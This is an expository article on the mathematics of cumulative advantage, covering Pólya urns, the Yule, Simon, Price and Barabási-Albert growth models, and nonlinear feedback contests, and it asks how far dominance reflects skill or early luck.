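# Cumulative advantage: does dominance reflect skill or luck?

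## What cumulative advantage is, and what "skill" and "luck" mean here

Cumulative advantage is a process in which competitors who already have more are more likely to gain more, or gain it faster. Famous scientists get more recognition than obscure ones for similar work, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton named the Matthew effect. Shoppers buy what other shoppers bought, and users join the network their friends are on. A small early lead can grow into dominance this way. That makes dominance hard to interpret, because the top competitor may be the most capable or may simply have had a good start.

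*Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2007) shows the mechanism in an experiment run in October 2006 at nine branches of a Szechuan restaurant chain in Beijing, which had about 60 hot dishes on its menu. At five branches, some tables got a plaque listing the five dishes that had sold best there the week before. At the other four, some tables got a plaque of five "sample dishes", which included the top three sellers but didn't indicate that they were popular. The remaining tables got no plaque. The popularity list raised demand for the listed dishes by 13 to 18% on average (13 to 20% in the version that Cai and colleagues published in 2009), while the sample list had no significant effect. So diners were responding to learning that other people had ordered a dish, not just to seeing its name.

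Now suppose a branch updates its list every week. Diners like two dishes equally well, but a handful of orders puts one fifth in the ranking and the other sixth, so only the first of them makes the list. Being listed brings that dish extra orders, which help keep it there. The experiment covered only one round of this loop, a week of sales followed by eight days of plaques. It shows that popularity increases demand, but not how far apart the two dishes' sales would have grown over repeated rounds.

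### Fitness, head start, feedback strength

Much of the mathematical work on such contests uses one formula. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, introduce it with rival car technologies. Customers arrive one at a time, and competitor $i$, who already has $k_i$ customers, wins the next one with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_i k_i^{\beta}}{\alpha_1 k_1^{\beta} + \alpha_2 k_2^{\beta} + \cdots}$$

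In these models, skill is represented by $\alpha_i$, the competitor's **fitness**, which is its built-in power to attract gains apart from what it already holds. A **head start** is an advantage in present size, $k$. The exponent $\beta$ is the **feedback strength**. Feedback is sublinear when $\beta$ is below 1, linear at 1 and superlinear above 1. If two equally fit competitors have 12 and 10 customers, the larger one has a 50% chance of winning the next customer at $\beta = 0$, where size makes no difference, 52% at $\beta = 0.5$, 55% at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at $\beta = 2$.

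The fitness ratio, $r$, is the better competitor's fitness divided by the worse one's, so $r = 1.1$ is a 10% edge. With linear feedback, a competitor with this edge and 10 customers is as likely to win the next customer as a rival with 11. A fitness edge and a head start can therefore have the same effect on a single step, which is partly why they are hard to tell apart afterwards.

**Dominance** is a large and lasting lead in share. Mathematicians often use a stricter definition. Gottfried and Grosskinsky define three grades of monopoly: a competitor's share tends to 100%, its rivals win only finitely many more customers, or its rivals never win another customer. A market can be very lopsided without meeting any of these definitions.

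In *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) say that they know of no precise mathematical definition of cumulative advantage that works in general. They treat it as a form of path dependence, meaning that past performance causally affects future performance, in which each success makes further successes more likely. Sociologists add that it concerns how the paths of several actors diverge, not the growth of any one of them (*Cumulative advantage*, a 2021 handbook chapter). A firm that grows quickly in a market where every firm grows just as quickly is not an example.

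### The Pólya urn with two equal competitors

Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published the simplest model in 1923. Pólya was thinking partly of the spread of infectious disease (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Each colour is a competitor, each ball is a unit of success, and a colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its present share. In the terms above, fitness is equal and feedback is linear.

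The first ball drawn is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the next ball has a two-thirds chance of being red. Two reds in a row therefore have probability $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$, and so do two blacks. The remaining third is the probability of drawing one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold three reds and one black, two of each, or one red and three blacks.

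The pattern holds for any number of draws $n$. Each sequence with $k$ reds has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever order the colours come in, and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives a probability of $1/(n+1)$ for every number of reds from 0 to $n$. In the long run, red's share settles down to a fixed value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

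The leader's share, the larger of the two, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. It exceeds 75% in half of all histories and 90% in one in five. Only the early draws distinguish the colours. If a fair coin replaced the urn, so that past success had no effect, the shares would approach 50–50 every time.

Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of this "random limit". The confusing part is probably that red's share settles down without being pulled towards any particular value. Red's expected share after the next draw is always its current share. The share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first ball moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, and the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The first two draws account for half of the variance in the final share,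 and the first eighteen for nine-tenths of it.

Early chance matters most when the contest starts small. Pemantle's general result is that if an urn starts with $a$ red and $b$ black balls, the long-run share of red follows a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution. With ten balls of each colour, this distribution is a hump centred on one half. Its standard deviation is about 0.11, compared with 0.29 when the urn starts with one of each, and the leader ends above 75% in fewer than one history in fifty.

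"Small" here means small relative to each gain. If every draw adds $\Delta$ balls instead of one, the limit becomes Beta($a/\Delta$, $b/\Delta$) (*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks*, 2023). An urn that starts with ten balls of each colour and gains ten at a time therefore behaves just like one that starts with one of each and gains one at a time. By the same logic, a firm with a hundred customers whose next contract might bring another hundred is still early in its contest.

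Linear feedback also eventually fixes who leads. Jiang, Sun and colleagues prove in *On the Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* that two equal competitors will tie for a last time under linear feedback, whereas without feedback they would keep exchanging the lead forever. If each starts with one ball, the chance of another tie after $t$ draws is roughly $0.8/\sqrt{t}$, which is 8% after a hundred draws and 0.8% after ten thousand. Whoever leads after a hundred draws will therefore very likely stay ahead, even though the two competitors are equally good.

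### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about whether success reflects merit often conflate three questions: whether the better competitor is more likely to win, how long winning takes, and whether an observer can tell from the outcome who was better. These questions can have different answers even in the same contest.

Whether the better competitor is likely to win depends on what counts as winning, and that is slippery even when nobody is better. Give red two balls and black one, with equal fitness. Red's expected long-run share is two-thirds, but its chance of ending up ahead is three-quarters. (Jiang and colleagues give the trailing side's chance of winning as its initial share, here one-third. That is its expected share. Its chance of finishing in front is one-quarter.)

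A result about the long run can be true but irrelevant if it takes too long to appear. Pemantle describes a variant, Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Suppose a draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the opposite colour. The shares then go to 50–50 with certainty, however lopsided the start. But the expected gap from one half shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-2/1001}$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so multiplying the number of draws by a million reduces the gap by less than 3%. No real market lasts long enough for that equality to matter. Skill can also take a long time to prevail. Under linear feedback the fitter competitor always ends up ahead, but in one simulation by Jiang and colleagues a competitor with a 10% edge needed 69,426 steps to get there.

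Records of success cannot always show whether skill or luck produced them. In one hypothetical population, each scientist's talent is a fixed probability of success per paper, unaffected by past success, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, all scientists are identical and their successes follow the Pólya urn. Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that any given sequence of successes and failures is exactly as likely in one population as in the other, so no statistical test on the records can tell them apart, no matter how many careers it covers. Yet lasting differences between careers come entirely from talent in the first population and entirely from early chance in the second.

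### What counts as luck, and what counts as skill

Luck includes chance events, such as which ball comes out of the urn, and the order in which things happen. In an example from *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint. The hints are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer that hint, which cancels her own, so she goes by the prior odds and also picks A. The third person learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was. All hundred end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the person who arrived first had come last, all hundred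 would have gone to B. Everyone chooses rationally in both cases, with the same tastes and the same private hints.

Other authors separate skill from luck differently. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) distinguishes talent from "social circumstances" such as family and schooling, and uses "luck" only for the random remainder. In the models' terms, a good upbringing is partly a head start and partly a cause of fitness. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, define luck much more narrowly. Their luck parameter is the fraction of games that are effectively coin tosses, half of which even an infinitely good player would lose. An ordinary upset by a slightly weaker player does not count. By this standard they find little evidence of luck in sports and games, though chance could still decide many close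 matches.

Any measurement of skill also depends on the contest and on who has entered. Jerdee and Newman count the levels of skill in a competition, where one level is the gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time. Chess has many levels between beginner and grandmaster, but a tournament open only to international masters has few. The skill chain, an idea from Elias and colleagues that *Ludometrics* (2018) takes up, is a line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Chess might give a chain of 10 to 15 people and the dice game Yahtzee two or three, but the length depends on the population the players come from.

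A fitness ratio therefore applies only to particular competitors in a particular contest. A 10% edge over this year's rivals may be gone next year if they improve. Fitness also need not mean merit in any wider sense, since a firm can attract customers through a better product or better advertising, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The more evenly matched the competitors are, the more the final ranking depends on chance, even if all of them are excellent. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* makes this point about finalists, whose talents differ far less than their prizes do.

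### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show what follows from a given fitness ratio and feedback strength, but not which values hold in a real market. Experiments that start the same competitors over in several parallel runs come closest to a direct test. In the best-known one, people downloaded songs in several separate "worlds" where they could see the earlier downloads. The sociologist Duncan Watts, in a passage that Cornell Alumni Magazine reprinted, mentions a song that ranked first of 48 in one world and 40th in another. Other researchers have assigned early success at random and tracked the results, or have looked for natural experiments in science, where near-identical candidates fell on either side of a cut-off.

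Size distributions and career records are far more plentiful but much harder to interpret, for the reason the urn and its twin illustrate. Rivalries between technologies, and between the companies now developing AI, have the highest stakes, but each has happened only once.

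## Growth models in which no competitor is better

Models in which every competitor is equally good show how much inequality cumulative advantage can produce by itself. The Pólya urn is such a model for a fixed set of competitors. Four classic models, published between 1925 and 1999, cover growing populations, where new genera, towns, scientific papers or web pages keep arriving and compete with the old ones. In all four, the fitness ratio is 1 and feedback is linear. Competitors differ only in when they arrived and how lucky they were afterwards.

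### Yule's genera

Biologists group similar species into genera. Many genera contain a single species, fewer contain two, and a few contain a hundred or more. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, Yule (1925) tried to explain this pattern. In his model, every species has the same chance of producing another species of its genus in a given period, so a genus of ten species grows ten times as fast as a genus of one. Every genus also has the same chance of founding a new genus, and nothing dies out. Yule admitted that equal chances were "unlikely to be in accordance with the facts", but he needed them to keep the mathematics simple.

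The average genus then doubles in size over a fixed period, which Yule put at two or three million years for flowering plants. Even genera of the same age differ in size through luck. After two doubling periods they average four species, but a quarter of them still have only one, and about one in a hundred has 17 or more.

Age separates the genera much further. The number of genera also grows exponentially, so most are young and small. Genera founded one doubling period earlier are fewer by a fixed factor but twice as large on average. This produces a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the number of genera by roughly the same factor. In one of Yule's worked examples, genera with one species are 0.87 doubling periods old on average, those with ten species 3.22, and those with a hundred 6.40. In this model, a genus has a hundred species mostly because it is old.

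Yule fitted the model to four sets of real genera and called the agreement "extraordinarily close". But he had estimated the model's constants from the same data. The fit was also good despite the model leaving out extinction, so a good fit evidently doesn't require correct assumptions.

### Simon's derivation

Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, noticed that the distributions of word frequencies in a text, papers per scientist, city populations, and incomes all look much like Yule's. Since these things have so little else in common, he conjectured that any similarity must lie in the underlying probability mechanism.

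In Simon's model, units arrive one at a time. Each unit founds a new entity with probability $\alpha$ (unrelated to the fitness $\alpha_i$) and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its size. For a text, the units are the words on the page and the entities are the distinct words. The next word is either new to the text or a repeat, and words already used more often are more likely to be repeated.

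After $t$ arrivals there are $t$ units in total. Let $N_k(t)$ be the expected number of entities with exactly $k$ units. A particular entity of size $k$ gains the next unit with probability $(1-\alpha)k/t$, so for $k \geq 2$

$$N_k(t+1) - N_k(t) = \frac{1-\alpha}{t}\left[(k-1)N_{k-1}(t) - kN_k(t)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets counts entities that grow from $k-1$ to $k$, and the second counts those that grow past $k$. Entities of size 1 come from new foundings instead:

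$$N_1(t+1) - N_1(t) = \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{t}N_1(t)$$

In the long run the proportions settle down, so that $N_k(t) = n_k t$ for some constant $n_k$. Substituting this into both equations removes $t$ and leaves

$$n_1 = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}} = \frac{k-1}{k + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

For large $k$, the ratio on the right is approximately $1 - \left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)/k$. If sizes followed a power law $k^{-\gamma}$, the same ratio would be approximately $1 - \gamma/k$. The two match when

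$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ the exponent is about 2.11. The average entity has ten units, because one unit in ten founds an entity. But 53% of entities have only one unit, about one in 160 has at least a hundred, and one in 2,000 has at least a thousand. If units instead joined existing entities at random, regardless of size, the average would still be ten, but only one entity in 34,000 would reach a hundred units, and practically none would reach a thousand. So the feedback accounts for nearly all of the very large entities.

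### How much the first entrant gains

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2018) shows that the first entity, which is also the largest, ends up larger than Simon's power law implies by a factor of about $1/\alpha$. Simon's formula does not capture this because the first entity is only one of a growing number, so it vanishes from the distribution in the limit that Simon studied.

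The reason is that the first entity has no competitors for a while. When $\alpha = 0.1$, the second arrives at step 11 on average, and until then every unit joins the first. After a million arrivals, the first entity holds 26% of all units on average, while one that arrived at step 11 holds about 3%. When $\alpha = 0.01$, the first entity's average share is 87%. Newcomers dilute the first entity's share slowly. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the system has to grow about a thousandfold for that share to halve.

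A later entrant starts with one unit and competes against everything already there, so its chance of gaining the next unit falls as the total grows. Dodds and colleagues find that its expected wait for a second unit is infinite, but once it has two, its expected wait for a third is finite. An entrant therefore gains a lot if it can get its second unit some other way, such as by buying its first customers.

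Arrival order only partly determines the final ranking. In a thousand simulated histories with $\alpha = 0.01$, each entity's median final rank was close to its place in the order of arrival. But luck could move an entity far from that median. From around the tenth arrival onwards, the range containing 95% of an entity's final ranks spanned two orders of magnitude.

### Price's citations

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price wanted to explain why a few papers collect most of the citations, and more generally any data in which "success seems to breed success". In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), he started from the Pólya urn, in which drawing a black ball makes red less likely on the next draw. Nothing happens to a paper when nobody cites it, so Price changed the model to reward success without punishing failure. Papers also start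 with no citations, and would never get any if new citations were strictly proportional to old ones, so he counted publication as the first success.

This is Simon's model expressed in citations per paper. If papers average nine citations each, they average ten successes, counting publication as one, so $\alpha = 0.1$ and the exponent is again 2.11. In general, the exponent is 2 plus one over the mean number of citations. An index covering a shorter period records fewer citations per paper, so its distribution should fall more steeply. Price expected exponents of about 6 for a three-month index, 3 for one year and 2.2 for five years, and measured 5.3, 3.2 and 2.1. This is a better test than Yule's because the mean number of citations alone has to account for all three exponents.

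Price then noticed that his process was too slow. The literature was growing by about 7% a year, so each success produced only 0.07 new ones a year, and a paper needed about 14 successes before it could expect one more each year. The most cited paper, published by Lowry and colleagues in 1951, collected 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972. At 7% growth a year, a paper starting with one success would need roughly 150 years to reach that total.

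He concluded that other scientists judge a paper as soon as they hear of it and give it a first pulse of citations, which in most cases probably determines its later history. He wrote that the size of this pulse must be a measure of "quality", which adds skill to a model that had none. The timing does show that something faster than the feedback separates papers early on, but that need not be quality. A famous author or a fashionable subject could produce the same pulse.

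### Barabási and Albert's network

In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a model to explain why a few web pages have enormous numbers of links. They had found similar patterns in citations and among film actors who had worked together. Their model combines growth with preferential attachment. At each step one new node arrives and makes $m$ links to existing nodes, choosing each with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that Price's work already included preferential attachment, but the 1999 paper appeared just as data on large networks was becoming available, and it became far more influential.

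The growth law takes only a few lines. Each link has two ends, so after $t$ steps the nodes have about $2mt$ link-ends between them. A node with $k$ links therefore receives any particular new link with probability $k/2mt$. There are $m$ new links per step, which gives an expected growth rate of

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = m \times \frac{k}{2mt} = \frac{k}{2t}$$

Rearranging gives $dk/k = dt/2t$, and integrating gives $\ln k = \frac12 \ln t + \text{constant}$. A node that enters at time $s$ starts with $m$ links, which fixes the constant:

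$$k(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{0.5}$$

With $m = 5$, a node that entered at time 100 has about 50 links by time 10,000, when a second node enters with 5. At time 1,000,000, the first has about 500 links and the second about 50. The gap has grown from 45 links to 450, but the ratio is still ten to one and does not change after that.

In this formula, nodes differ only in $s$, their time of entry. Dividing the growth rate by $k$ shows that at any moment every node grows by the same percentage, $1/(2t)$ per step, whatever its size. An older node is larger because it was already growing before the younger one entered, when the network was small and the percentage rate was higher, and the younger one never catches up.

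A node has more than $k$ links if it entered before time $m^2t/k^2$. The fraction of such nodes is therefore $m^2/k^2$, so the size distribution is a power law with exponent 3. With $m = 5$, 1% of nodes have more than 50 links, and on average they are the first 1% to arrive. The oldest quarter of the nodes holds half of all link-ends.

Age would matter even without preferential attachment, because older nodes have had more time to collect links. If newcomers linked to existing nodes at random, a node's expected number of links would be $m(1 + \ln(t/s))$. At time 1,000,000 the two nodes in the example would then have about 51 and 28 links, and their ratio would keep shrinking towards one. Barabási and Albert simulated this variant and found that the power law disappeared. When they kept preferential attachment but fixed the number of nodes, a power law appeared at first but did not last.

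These results are averages, and individual nodes vary around them by chance. If each new node brings only one link, the node that entered at time 10,000 ends up ahead of the one that entered at time 100 in roughly one history in eleven. If each brings five, this happens in fewer than one history in a thousand, because a node's early luck averages out over its five starting links.

The simple model doesn't match the web very well. In *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, Albert and Barabási list several surveys, the largest covering 200 million pages, in which the exponent for incoming links was about 2.1. At the model's exponent of 3, pages with ten times as many links are a thousand times rarer. At 2.1 they are only about 126 times rarer, so the real web is much more unequal. The 1999 paper suggests modifications that change the exponent, such as making some of the links one-way.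 Since a model that can be adjusted this way fits the data more easily, we learn less from a good fit.

### What follows about real inequality

These models prove that extreme inequality doesn't require any difference in skill. A firm could become a thousand times larger than its rivals even if they were all equally good, so the gap alone doesn't show that the firm is much better.

The models don't prove that real inequality arose this way. Suppose there were no feedback and a firm's size were $e^x$, where $x$ is its skill. If skill were exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.9, firm sizes would have the same 2.11 exponent as Simon's model at $\alpha = 0.1$. Yet *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* reports that people often treat a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment. Size data can sometimes help distinguish between these explanations, but only with tests that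 go beyond the exponent.

Barabási and Albert suggest that similar mechanisms could explain social and economic disparities, since people favour whoever is more visible, "irrespective of the nature and the origin of this visibility". But whether dominance reflects skill or luck depends mostly on the origin of that visibility. Newcomers would flock to the early leaders in the same way if those leaders had become visible by being better. The equal-skill models do make one clearly testable prediction, that latecomers rarely overtake much older rivals. Models in which competitors differ in fitness change that prediction.

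### Identical groups that drift apart

Inequality between equals can also arise without preferential attachment. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups competing for college places over many generations. Each person is either a "high type" or a "low type". The college admits high types first and treats the groups equally. Anyone who attends becomes or remains a high type with probability $p$, while low types who are not admitted stay low.

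An early lead shrinks over the generations, even though college helps people who are already ahead. Some of the leading group's high types fail each generation, and the college fills its spare places with low types, who are more common in the trailing group. With places for 30% of the population and $p = 0.9$, both groups tend towards 27% high types, and a small gap halves in about five generations. At $p = 0.99$, halving takes nearly fifty. New gaps keep appearing by chance, and they can be large when groups are small and places are scarce. With 100 people per group and places for 10%, the largest gap in a hundred generations averaged about half of what Pokharel and colleagues treat as the maximum.

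They then add a small bonus for whichever group is ahead. Members of that group who miss out on college become more likely, by $\varepsilon$, to be high types in the next generation, perhaps because they have more successful people to learn from or to hire them. This bonus makes the gap last. With places for 30%, $p = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and no other way for people outside college to be high types, the equations settle at about 35% high types in one group and 20% in the other. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.15, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

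The bonus has this effect because the group that is ahead gets all of it, even if it leads by only one person. A random fluctuation that would otherwise have faded is therefore enough to make the two groups diverge. However, the equations track averages, and in a small population another run of luck could still put the other group ahead, which would then get the bonus.

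## Two competitors of unequal skill

In the growth models above, only age and luck could separate the competitors. Now suppose there are just two, and one is better. Let $X$ be the number of units (customers, citations or links) that the better one holds, and $Y$ the worse one's number. The better one wins the next unit with probability

$$\frac{rX^{\beta}}{rX^{\beta} + Y^{\beta}}$$

This is the general formula for two competitors, with their fitnesses replaced by the ratio $r$ between them. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) derives how long such a contest lasts at every feedback strength. Most of the examples below use $r = 1.1$.

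### Where the two grow equally fast

At any moment, the better competitor's expected gain is proportional to $rX^{\beta}$, so its percentage growth is proportional to $rX^{\beta-1}$. The worse one's is proportional to $Y^{\beta-1}$. The two rates are equal when

$$\frac{X}{Y} = r^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

At this ratio, neither competitor tends to gain share. What happens on either side of it depends on $\beta$.

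When $\beta$ is below 1, percentage growth slows with size, so a competitor above its balance point falls back towards it and one below catches up. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that the shares settle at the balance point from any starting sizes, and the worse competitor permanently keeps part of the total. For $r = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the better competitor ends up 1.21 times as large as the worse one, with 55% of the total. At $\beta = 0.9$ it ends up 2.6 times as large, with 72%.

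When $\beta$ is above 1, percentage growth rises with size, so any departure from the balance point tends to widen. The same ratio is now a tipping point, above which the better competitor tends to dominate and below which the worse one does.

When $\beta$ is exactly 1, the better competitor's percentage growth is always $r$ times its rival's, whatever their sizes. Its share is therefore certain to approach 100%, however far behind it starts. The rival keeps winning units forever, but its share shrinks toward zero.

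These results describe the long run. The table gives the chance that the less skilled competitor is ahead at earlier stages, when $r = 1.1$ and each competitor starts with one unit.

| Feedback strength | Better one's long-run share | Worse one ahead after 1,000 new units | Worse one ahead after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 52% | 6% | practically never |
| 0.5 | 55% | 13% | practically never |
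| 1 | 100% | 35% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% or 0% | 45% | 45% |

The more skilled competitor reliably leads when feedback is weak, but gains little from leading. When feedback is strong, the winner gets everything, and a 10% edge in skill hardly affects who wins. So the most extreme dominance is the weakest evidence of skill, at least in contests that start small.

### Linear feedback: certain victory, long delay

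Consider the first three units at $\beta = 1$. The better competitor takes all of them with probability

$$\frac{1.1}{2.1} \times \frac{2.2}{3.2} \times \frac{3.3}{4.3} \approx 0.28$$

and the worse one does so with probability

$$\frac{1}{2.1} \times \frac{2}{3.1} \times \frac{3}{4.1} \approx 0.22$$

With equal skill, each competitor would have a 0.25 probability of winning the first three. A 10% edge therefore shifts the early odds only slightly. If the worse competitor wins the first three, it leads four units to one and has a 78% chance of winning the next.

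It is easier to see how long such a lead lasts if we replace the urn with alarm clocks. Each unit has its own clock, which rings at random moments, and each ring earns the clock's owner a new unit with a new clock. The better competitor's clocks ring $r$ times as often as the worse one's. The order in which the two competitors gain units then has exactly the same probabilities as in the urn, but the two sets of clocks run independently, so we can work out each competitor's growth separately. *A note on Pólya urns* (Janson, 2025) sets out this standard argument for a closely related model, in which the better colour gains more balls per draw instead of winning more draws.

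Each grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. After time $t$, $Y$ is proportional to $e^{t}$ and $X$ to $e^{rt}$, apart from random factors that the first few rings largely determine. Eliminating $t$ gives

$$X \approx C\,Y^{r}, \qquad \frac{X}{Y} \approx C\,Y^{r-1}$$

where $C$ is a random constant. Pemantle gives the same limit for the version with unequal gains per draw. In the long run, luck affects only $C$, while skill sets the exponent. The exponent always wins eventually, because $Y^{r-1}$ grows without limit and $C$ doesn't change. But when $r = 1.1$, $Y^{0.1}$ grows extremely slowly.

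Suppose feedback is linear and the better competitor has a 10% edge, but the worse one is ten times as large and both are big enough that further luck hardly matters. While the worse one grows tenfold, the better one grows $10^{1.1}$-fold, or 12.6-fold, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 7.9. Closing it completely takes ten such rounds, in which the worse competitor grows $10^{10}$-fold. If it started with 100 customers, it would have a trillion when the better one caught up, more than a hundred times the number of people alive, so in practice the gap never closes.

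In general, the better competitor closes a gap of $d$ to one once the worse competitor has grown by a factor of $d^{1/(r-1)}$. For a tenfold gap, this factor is 100,000 when $r = 1.2$, 100 when $r = 1.5$ and 10 when $r = 2$. Small gaps close after much less growth. At $r = 1.1$, the better competitor catches a rival that is 10% larger once the rival has grown 2.6-fold, but catches one that is twice as large only after it has grown about a thousandfold.

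With weaker feedback, the better competitor also catches up sooner. At $\beta = 0.5$ and $r = 1.1$, it closes a tenfold gap by the time the worse competitor has grown about 61-fold. Without any feedback, it does so by the time the worse competitor has grown tenfold. So whether a modest edge can overcome a large head start depends at least as much on the strength of the feedback as on the size of the edge.

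### How long until the last tie

Jiang and colleagues measure a contest's length by the time of its last tie, after which one competitor leads forever. In their earlier paper, on linear feedback, they prove that the probability of a tie at time $t$ or later falls as a power of $t$. If the better competitor starts with $x_0$ units, the exponent is roughly $(r-1)x_0$. With $r = 1.1$ and one unit, the exponent is about 0.1, so the average time of the last tie is infinite, and waiting a thousand times longer only halves the chance that the last tie is still to come.

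For equal competitors the exponent is 0.5, so a slight difference in skill makes contests last longer. This is because a contest ends at the last tie. When the competitors are equal, whoever gets an early lead usually keeps it, so the contest ends early. When one is slightly better, the worse one may take the lead but can't keep it permanently. The last tie then comes only when the better competitor finally catches up, possibly after an enormous delay. Jiang and colleagues call this the "struggle of the fittest". The better competitor still benefits from its edge, since without it, it would have lost about half of these contests permanently.

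The delay before the fitter competitor prevails is sensitive to $r$. In the run mentioned earlier, a competitor with a 10% edge took 69,426 steps to prevail. Jiang and colleagues repeated the contest at other fitness ratios with the same sequence of random numbers, so the early luck was identical. The competitor that was unlucky at the start soon fell behind for good when fitness was equal, but won quickly with an edge of 20% or 50%.

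The exponent depends on the better competitor's starting size but not on its rival's, which mostly affects how high the curve starts. A competitor that starts with more units has more chances to show its skill before luck has settled its position. If both start with ten units instead of one, the worse competitor leads in about 20% of histories after a thousand new units, down from 35%, and in about 1% after a million, down from 22%.

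Even long contests have few ties, however. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the two start level, the probability of $n$ or more ties is at most $\left(\frac{2}{r+1}\right)^{n-1}$. For $r = 1.1$, the average number of ties is therefore at most 21, counting the one at the start, even if the contest lasts for millions of steps. The 2016 paper extends this bound to every feedback strength.

In a typical long contest, therefore, the worse competitor leads for a long time before the better one overtakes it. By the time they draw level, both are so large that a single unit hardly changes their shares. From then on, the contest behaves like repeated tosses of a coin with a 52% bias towards the better competitor. The lead may change hands a few times, but the bias soon puts the better competitor ahead. At almost any point before the overtaking, an observer would see the worse competitor holding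 a stable lead.

When $\beta$ is below 1, such delays are far less likely. Jiang and colleagues show that the probability that the last tie comes after time $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct^{1-\beta}}$, for some positive constant $c$, and so eventually faster than any power of $t$. An edge in skill clearly shortens contests when $\beta$ is between one half and 1. When $\beta$ is one half or less, two equal competitors would exchange the lead forever, and an edge in skill brings that exchange to an end.

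### Superlinear feedback: the worse one can take everything

The alarm clocks also explain why the worse competitor can win outright when $\beta$ is above 1. Each competitor now has a single clock, which speeds up as the competitor grows. At $\beta = 2$, the worse competitor waits one unit of time on average for its first gain, then a quarter, then a ninth, and so on. These waits add up to a finite total of about 1.64. The better competitor's waits are shorter by a factor of 1.1 and add up to about 1.50. Either competitor, considered alone, would therefore gain infinitely many units in a finite time.

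Whoever gets there first wins every remaining unit, and the other keeps only what it had at that moment. The total waits are random, so either competitor can be first. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that one competitor wins all but finitely many units, with certainty, if and only if the waits have a finite sum for at least one of them. For power-law feedback, this means $\beta > 1$. At $\beta = 1$, the waits are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum is infinite.

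A 10% edge in skill has little effect on who wins if both competitors start with few units. When $\beta = 2$ and each starts with one unit, the worse competitor ends up with a monopoly in about 45% of histories. The first wait accounts for 92% of the variance in a competitor's total waiting time, so the first unit or two largely decide the outcome. Pemantle recounts that the economist W. Brian Arthur and his co-authors used urn models of this kind to argue that an inferior technology could end up with a monopoly.

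Chance matters much less when both competitors are already large, because random waits average out over many units while the difference in skill remains. If they start with ten units each, the worse one wins in 36% of histories. With 100 each, it wins in 12%, and with 1,000 each, in about one in ten thousand.

The same averaging also protects a head start. At large sizes, the outcome depends almost entirely on which side of the tipping point the contest begins:

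$$\frac{X}{Y} = r^{-1/(\beta-1)}$$

This is the balance ratio rewritten for $\beta > 1$. The tipping point can also be derived from the clocks. From sizes $X$ and $Y$, the better competitor's remaining waits add up to about $X^{1-\beta}/(r(\beta-1))$ and the worse one's to about $Y^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$. Setting these equal gives the same answer.

For $r = 1.1$ and $\beta = 2$, the tipping point is 0.91. The better competitor can win from slightly behind, but a 10% head start for its rival cancels its 10% edge. If it has 1,000 units and its rival has 1,200, the rival wins in more than 99.9% of histories. Stronger feedback reduces the head start needed to cancel a given edge. At $\beta = 1.1$ the tipping point is 0.39, so the worse competitor would need to be about 2.6 times as large, while at $\beta = 3$ a 5% head start is enough. If feedback grows exponentially with size instead of as a power,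 Gottfried and Grosskinsky find that a fixed ratio of fitness has no effect on who wins at large sizes, where only the head start matters.

For two equal competitors, the tipping point is exactly half of the total. Oliveira (2009), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proves that if one of them has a larger share than this when both are already large, its share will very probably never fall much below that level. He also shows that the loser's final size has a power-law tail, so the loser can grow very large before it stops.

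### When the worse one has to win

Under superlinear feedback, the length of a contest is some evidence of whether the better competitor won. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, contests won by the worse competitor were almost always decided early, while those won by the better one sometimes lasted very long, and their durations had a power-law tail. A worse competitor that is still behind after a long time has very little chance of winning. The better competitor can recover much later if it hasn't fallen far below the tipping point.

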